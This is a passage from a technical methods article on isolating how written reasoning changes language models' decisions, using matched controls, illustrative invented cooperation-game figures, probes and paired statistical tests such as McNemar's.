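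On other tasks, the immediate answer would usually be wrong. Garcia stopped two small Qwen models after each step of their reasoning on math word problems and asked for the answer. Of the problems they eventually got right, the models could answer fewer than 4% correctly after the first step, because they still had to work out the intermediate results.

Even perfect prediction wouldn't guarantee that the forced answer matches the answer after reasoning, because AUC measures only how well a probe ranks the cases. Suppose a probe used Qwen3-8B's activations before the trace to rank every moment in the group conversations perfectly by whether the model would speak after reasoning. The probe's AUC would be 1, but the model would still choose "speak" almost every time it had to answer without reasoning first.

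A probe applied before the trace is also limited, because the activations at that point depend only on the prompt and so are the same on every run. On the résumé prompts that Macar and colleagues selected because the answers varied, no probe could have predicted which runs of a given prompt would end in a yes. A probe can reach an AUC of 0.996 only if the model gives the same answer to most questions almost every time.

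A strong early leaning can still lose. Boppana and colleagues describe a question about the output of a line of code in Python 3. DeepSeek-R1 first leaned towards the answer that would be right in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in that answer rose to 90% as the model went through the options. At step 38, the trace turned to the difference between the two versions, and both the model's reasoning and the probe's prediction changed. In the grid task, when the eventual move already had a probability above 90%, there was still an 8.9% chance that the preferred move would change again later in the trace. (Qwen3-8B's early shift towards reading "some" as "not all" also reversed by the end of its reasoning.)

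The anachronism questions help explain how an answer can be both predictable and easy to change. The probes predicted the models' answers almost perfectly, yet a misleading trace changed 68% of them. On these questions, a model's own traces probably seldom contradict the answer it first leans towards, so it usually keeps that answer. When a trace does contradict it, the model often changes its answer to match the trace, much as gpt-oss-20b followed reasoning transplanted from another decision.

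To save computation, Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident and recorded the probe's prediction as the answer. Their results give a rough idea of how much reasoning is needed in practice. On MMLU, this method kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, with the threshold lowered to 80%, it kept the same share of accuracy and saved 50%. Even on MMLU, the easier benchmark, the method used about a third of the reasoning, whereas an immediate answer would have used none.

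## How can a matched control isolate the effect of reasoning?

An experiment that changes the wording, the text before the answer and the readout at once needs several matched controls, each changing only one of them. A single task with invented results is enough to show how these controls work together and what each contributes.

### Five measurements on one task

Suppose an experimenter writes 400 scenarios, each a one-shot game in which the model can put money into a joint project or keep it. The plain prompt describes the game and ends with "Give your choice as A or B." The reasoning prompt adds only the sentence "Think through the situation step by step before you choose" before that ending. With the plain prompt, the experimenter forces the answer before the model can write any reasoning, so the prompt doesn't need to forbid reasoning with words such as "only" and "directly", which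 would be another difference between the prompts.

The cue "Choice:" comes just before every forced answer. The model, scenarios and sampling settings stay fixed, as does the scoring rule, because the experimenter always draws one letter from the rescaled probabilities.

| Prompt | Text before the answer | Readout | Cooperation | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | Forced | 80% | – |
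| Reasoning | None | Forced | 65% | −15 points |
| Reasoning | Filler as long as the trace | Forced | 60% | −5 points |
| Reasoning | The model's own trace | Forced | 45% | −15 points |
| Reasoning | The model's own trace | Parsed | 42% | −3 points |

If a study compared only the top and bottom rows, reasoning would appear to lower cooperation by 38 points. The rows in between show that 15 of those points come from the wording, 5 from the extra text, 15 from the content of the trace and 3 from the readout. The trace effect is therefore 20 points (extra text plus content), and the 15 points that depend on what the model wrote are less than half of the total drop.

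The choice of filler affects how much of reasoning's effect is attributed to its content and how much to the extra text. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) compared several substitutes for a model's reasoning with an empty reasoning block on two exams. The models' own traces raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points over the empty block, depending on the model and exam. Random tokens of the same length left accuracy within about 4 points of the empty block, while traces from other questions changed it by between −18.4 and +3.0 points.

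A trace from another scenario would be a risky filler in the cooperation task, because it might contain arguments for keeping the money. If it lowered cooperation to 50%, only 5 points would seem to come from the content of the model's own trace. Random tokens contain no arguments, but they look nothing like reasoning. Using both fillers gives a range for the effect of content, which is less misleading than a single figure that depends on an arbitrary choice of filler.

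### The missing cell and the order of the steps

None of the five rows combines a trace with the plain prompt. To test that combination, the experimenter places the traces the model wrote under the reasoning prompt after the plain prompt and forces the answer again. Suppose cooperation is now 55%.

| | No trace | The stored traces |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 80% | 55% |
| Reasoning prompt | 65% | 45% |

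The traces lower cooperation by 25 points under the plain prompt and by 20 under the reasoning prompt. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

Interaction = (45 − 65) − (55 − 80) = −20 + 25 = +5 points

If the two effects added up, the wording would lower cooperation by 15 percentage points and the traces by 25, leaving it at 40%. Cooperation is actually 45%, so the effects overlap, perhaps because both draw the model's attention to its own payoff and the second reminder adds less than the first.

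Because of this overlap, the order of the steps changes how the 35-point total is divided. Starting with the wording gives 15 points to the wording and 20 to the trace, while starting with the trace gives 25 to the trace and 10 to the wording. Averaging the two orders gives 12.5 to the wording and 22.5 to the trace, but one order usually suits a practical question better. A developer whose product already contains the reasoning instruction needs the 20-point figure, because that is how much cooperation would change if the model stopped writing traces.

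The 25-point figure may not hold exactly for thinking mode under the plain prompt, where the model might write different traces. The replay also omits the plain prompt with filler, so it isn't yet clear how much of the 25 points comes from having extra text and how much from the text's content.

When Carlon and colleagues replayed traces this way, they saved the tokens' numerical identifiers rather than the text. Converting tokens to text and back can split the same words into different tokens, which would give the network a slightly different input.

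An interaction takes far more data to measure than a simple difference. With 400 scenarios and one recorded choice per scenario in each cell, the standard error of the interaction would be about 4.7 points if the four cells were independent, nearly as large as the interaction itself. Detecting the interaction with 80% probability would take about 2,800 scenarios, compared with fewer than 100 for the 20-point trace effect. Pairing the scenarios can reduce both numbers. The size of the interaction also depends on the scale. If the effects added up in log-odds instead of percentage points, the expected cooperation rate would be 36%, which is further from the observed 45%.

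### Separating the meaning of an instruction from its presence

The 15-point wording effect could come from the request to think or from adding any sentence at all. A placebo instruction with the same number of tokens, in the same position, can separate the two if it is irrelevant to the choice, for example "This scenario appears in a file with several other scenarios." If cooperation is 77% with the placebo and no trace, 3 of the 15 points come from adding a sentence and 12 from the meaning of the reasoning instruction.

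The irrelevant-number instruction in Carlon and colleagues' nine-prompt experiment was a placebo of this kind, but they did not match its length to that of the other instructions. It had 17 words, while the longest instruction had 34 and the concise one had 12.

The experiment needs several versions of the reasoning instruction, because one wording can't represent them all. Suppose five versions change cooperation by −4, −9, −15, −21 and −26 points. The average is still −15, but the 95% interval for the average effect of reasoning instructions in general runs from about −26 to −4. Testing more scenarios would hardly narrow it, because the uncertainty comes from the differences between wordings. The plain prompt needs several versions too. Buchanan and Foster's rewordings of a direct prompt often changed risk aversion at least as much as asking for reasoning did.

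Every scenario should also appear with cooperation as option A and as option B in every cell, because a model can still favour one letter after it has finished reasoning. Ballon and colleagues found that 27% of Qwen3-8B's traces contained a typesetting command that draws a box around an answer, and that this command pushed the model's forced answers towards the letter A. Accuracy fell substantially between 90% of the trace and the full trace, as the model put more probability on tokens other than the answer letters. If A always meant "cooperate", the shift towards A would make it look as though reasoning had made the model more generous.

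### One instruction, with thinking on or off

If a model has a thinking mode, the experimenter can skip the wording step by using the same plain prompt with thinking on and off, as Mendi and Bent did with their instruction for Qwen3-8B. A filler condition would still separate the effect of extra text from the effect of its content.

Turning on thinking mode doesn't guarantee that a model will write a reasoning trace, however. When Carlon and colleagues gave Qwen3 models open-ended maths problems in thinking mode, Qwen3-8B closed its reasoning block immediately in 980 of 4,011 responses (24%), and Qwen3-14B did so in 6%. If the same happened in the cooperation task, the difference between the two modes would understate the effect of writing a trace.

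Dropping responses that lack a reasoning trace could leave the thinking condition with harder scenarios than the other condition, because a model may skip reasoning mostly on scenarios that are easy for it. It is safer to keep every scenario, report the difference between the settings, and state how often the model wrote a trace.

### Asking for the decision before the explanation

An experimenter can also compare two prompts that both request reasoning, one asking the model to explain before it chooses and the other asking it to explain afterward. The model writes about the same amount in both cases, but because it produces text one token at a time, an explanation that follows the choice can't influence that choice.

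Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this order in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, using models that control vehicles and robots. In their navigation task, a model looks at a camera image from an underground car park and decides, for example, to turn right towards the exit. The researchers scored the decisions with F1, which combines the share of a model's decisions that are correct with the share of the correct decisions that it finds.

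| Training | Order when tested | Navigation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | Decision only | 73.49% |
| Reasoning first | Reasoning first | 72.14% |
| Decision first | Decision first | 74.50% |
| Equal mixture of both orders | Reasoning first | 71.71% |
| Equal mixture of both orders | Decision first | 74.04% |

The 2.4-point gain between the two models trained on a single order could come from the training or from the order used at test time. The last two rows are a better control because they use the same weights, and deciding first still gains 2.3 points. For this model, reasoning before deciding makes the decision slightly worse.

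The mixed training may have made that model unusual, though. When Lin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with padding tokens, the probability of the correct decision typically fell to about a sixth of its original value in the model trained to reason first. In the mixed model, it fell by only about a quarter. A model trained on both orders seems to rely much less on its reasoning, so its results may not apply to models that always reason first.

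Lin and colleagues also changed only the requested order in prompts for two general video models, without any training. Both models scored 1.1 to 4.1 points higher on all three benchmarks when the decision came first. These tasks all depend heavily on visual perception, so the direction of the effect could well be different for a sum or a cooperation game.

In the cooperation task, the 65% figure comes from a model that was told to think step by step but forced to answer before it could. The decision-first prompt, which asks for the choice first, is more natural and would show whether that figure is realistic. If it also gives about 65%, the interruption probably doesn't explain the wording effect. If it gives 78%, the interruption may account for most of the apparent wording effect. The decision-first prompt can also have an effect of its own, because expecting a justification may shift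 the model toward the option that is easier to defend.

### Closing the reasoning block

Several of these conditions require the experimenter to close a reasoning block that the model would have kept open, and each way of closing it can change the answer.

An empty thinking block is the usual baseline for models that have no switch for turning thinking off. Kou and colleagues used it for most of the open models outside the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. They list as a limitation that these models were not trained on empty blocks, so the answers may reflect the unfamiliar format as much as what the models would answer without reasoning.

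The choice of baseline can matter even for a model that has a switch for turning reasoning off. In Qwen3-8B, the 28.2-point fall in "not all" readings of "some" grew to 39.7 points when Kou and colleagues replaced the model's own off setting with a forced empty reasoning block. For "or", the two baselines gave similar results (36.4 and 33.3 points). The gap for "some" may be partly due to chance, because it comes from a small set of items and nearly disappeared on a larger set. When a model has a switch, running both baselines takes little extra work and shows how much the estimate depends on the baseline.

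The words used to close the reasoning block can themselves affect the answer. Qwen3's stopping phrase suggests time pressure and refers to "the solution based on the thinking", which doesn't exist when the block is empty or contains only filler. Carlon and colleagues prepared two alternatives, one that closes the block without comment and one that adds only "Based on my reasoning so far, my answer is:". The version without comment suits every condition, including those without a reasoning trace. Repeating part of the experiment with different closing words shows whether the wording affects the results.

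A model may also keep reasoning after the experimenter closes the reasoning block. In *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026) inserted the closing marker early in the traces of four reasoning models and measured how often the model later wrote a second one, as if it had only just finished reasoning. The average rate over five benchmarks ranged from 1.3% to 33.9%, depending on the model and the method for choosing the stopping point. It was below 3% in Qwen3-14B and above 20% in QwQ-32B.

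Koh and colleagues compared different ways of ending the reasoning in one model, R1-Distill-14B, on a set of maths problems. A second marker never appeared when the model had closed the reasoning block by itself. When the researchers closed it early, the rate rose with the amount of reasoning they removed, reaching about 40% when less than a tenth remained. The text before the second marker often contained "Wait", which these models use when they reconsider a step, but the text after it almost never did.

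This continued reasoning seems to affect the answers. Koh and colleagues made the model pay more attention to the inserted marker, which stopped most of the extra reasoning. In the 99 maths responses that had originally continued, accuracy fell from 91.9% to 79.8%. (Changing a model's attention could also have harmed its answers in other ways, although accuracy rose slightly in the responses that had not continued.)

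A model may resume reasoning after its trace is closed early, so a parsed answer may follow reasoning even in the condition that is supposed to have none. This would make the two conditions more alike and hide part of the trace effect. Searching for a second closing marker and counting the tokens before the answer will catch most cases. A forced answer avoids the problem, but a model that is about to resume reasoning may put little probability on A or B, which would show up as a low valid-option mass.

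### How much disagreement comes from chance

Many papers report the share of decisions that changed when a model reasoned first. Sampling alone can make this number large. Suppose a model picks A with a probability of 90% on every scenario, with or without reasoning. Two samples disagree if one is A and the other is B:

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

The two conditions would disagree on 18% of scenarios even if reasoning had no effect. Taking the majority of three samples in each condition lowers the figure to 5.4%, which could still be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

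A real effect may add surprisingly little to this noise. If reasoning lowers the probability of A from 90% to 80% on every scenario, the conditions disagree on 26% of them. Two samples from the same condition would disagree 18% of the time without reasoning and 32% with it, an average of 25%. The treatment therefore adds only one point. In general, if p and q are the probabilities of A in the two conditions:

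Disagreement between conditions − average disagreement within conditions = (p − q)²

Here (0.9 − 0.8)² is 0.01. When the probabilities vary between scenarios, the formula gives the average of the squared changes, so it can detect effects that cancel out in the overall rate. If reasoning raises the probability of A by 30 points on half of the scenarios and lowers it by 30 on the other half, the overall rate doesn't change, but the excess disagreement is 9 points. The experimenter has to run both conditions at least twice to calculate it.

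### Pairing the scenarios

Since every scenario appears in every cell, the experimenter should compare each one with itself. In the simplest case, with one recorded choice per scenario, the model cooperates in 260 of 400 scenarios under the reasoning prompt with no trace, and in 180 with its own trace. Suppose that the choices pair up like this:

| | Cooperates with trace | Keeps the money with trace |
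|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without trace | 150 | 110 |
| Keeps the money without trace | 30 | 110 |

McNemar's test uses only the 140 scenarios on which the choice changed. If the trace had no overall effect, changes in the two directions would be equally likely, so about 70 each way. The standard formula compares the actual numbers, b = 110 and c = 30:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 79² / 140 = 44.6

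A value this large would occur by chance less than once in a billion experiments. The 30 changes in the opposite direction may all be sampling noise. Such noise moves choices both ways, so it makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Pairing matters most for small effects. The readout lowers cooperation from 45% to 42%, or from 180 scenarios to 168. If these are treated as two separate groups, they differ by 3 points with a standard error of about 3.5, so chance could easily explain the difference. But if 12 scenarios switched away from cooperation and none switched toward it, the probability of such a one-sided result by chance is 2 × 0.5¹², or about 0.0005. With so few changes, the experimenter should use this exact calculation instead of the χ² formula, as Carlon and colleagues do when fewer than 25 scenarios change.

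McNemar's test assumes the pairs are independent, which is no longer true when each scenario has two option orders and eight traces. Carlon and colleagues deal with this by averaging the results within each question and then resampling whole questions. The computer draws 400 scenarios at random with replacement, keeps all the option orders and traces for each one, recalculates the effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

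Treating eight traces for each of 400 scenarios as 3,200 independent results would exaggerate the precision. If half of the variation in the measured effect comes from differences between scenarios, the interval would be less than half as wide as it should be. More traces per scenario can't make up for a narrow choice of scenarios. The instruction with a 512-token limit and strategy advice gained 0.4 points in the nine-prompt experiment, but 2.5 points (0.4 to 4.8) when Carlon and colleagues tested it on a different set of 500 questions.

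An experiment with many conditions also needs wider intervals, because at least one comparison is likely to look significant by chance. With eight instructions and two cutoffs, Carlon and colleagues made 16 comparisons. Adjusting for all 16 widened the interval for the concise instruction at 512 tokens from 2.1–5.6 points to 1.7–6.0.

When the treatment is a training method, each training run counts as one observation. In Mendi and Bent's three runs with the same reward, the gap between half a reasoning trace and filler changed sign between runs, yet it was statistically significant in each by McNemar's test. Those results were valid for the individual models but could not establish the reward's general effect.

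### Refusals and unreadable answers

Dropping refusals and unreadable replies can reverse the sign of a small effect. Suppose 42% of replies in the parsed condition are choices to cooperate, 50% are choices to keep the money, and 8% are refusals or unreadable. Leaving out the 8% would raise the cooperation rate to 42 / 92, or 45.7%. The readout effect would change from −3 points to almost +1, although the replies are the same.

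Excluding unreadable answers can distort comparisons on real data too. Carlon and colleagues let Qwen3-14B reason for up to 2,048 tokens and then write an answer, with and without an instruction that stated a token limit. They counted unreadable answers as wrong and found accuracies of 71.4% with the instruction and 71.3% without it. But 99.5% of the answers were readable with the instruction, compared with 97.5% without it. Excluding the unreadable answers would change the accuracies to about 71.8% and 73.1%, and the instruction would seem to lower accuracy by more than a percentage point.

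When a choice has no correct answer, replies can't be scored as wrong. The best solution is to report how often the model cooperates, keeps the money, or does neither, as shares of all scenarios. Kou and colleagues instead calculated their rates only from replies that committed to an answer, so a change in how often a model commits could also change those rates.

### What to report

Readers can check a comparison between immediate and reasoned answers if the paper includes:

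- the full text of every prompt, paraphrase and placebo, and the words that close the reasoning block
- the model version, thinking setting, sampling settings and length limit in each condition
- the rate in every cell, and the order of the steps in any decomposition
- the distribution of trace lengths, with the share of traces that are empty or cut off
- the valid-option mass, and how often forced and written answers agree on the same item
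- refusals and unreadable answers as shares of all items
- separate results for each option order and each paraphrase
- the disagreement between two runs of the same condition
- the number of items, the samples per item, and the number of choices that changed in each direction

### A cheaper design without logits

An experimenter who can't see token probabilities can still separate the effect of requesting an explanation from the effect of writing one before choosing. The experimenter asks for a choice alone, a choice followed by an explanation, or an explanation followed by a choice, and parses the choice from each response. If, for example, the model cooperates 79%, 64% and 42% of the time respectively, the request accounts for about 15 points of the drop and writing the explanation first for about 22. Those 22 points combine the effects of the extra text and its content, and the two explanation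 prompts also differ slightly in wording.

With 400 scenarios in both option orders, each prompt takes 800 calls. Repeating the plain and explanation-first prompts to measure noise brings the total to 4,000. The decision-first calls can stop right after the model's choice, because later text can't change it. In the navigation task used by Lin and colleagues, a decision took three tokens and an explanation about 130, so stopping early would cut the output by a factor of about 44.

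Like any readout based on sampled text, this design fails if the model does hidden reasoning before its first visible word. The experimenter has to turn thinking off or, where the provider doesn't allow that, compare the lowest effort setting with the highest, as Kou and colleagues did with GPT-5. The comparison between effort settings would show almost no difference if the model settles its choice within the first few hidden sentences.
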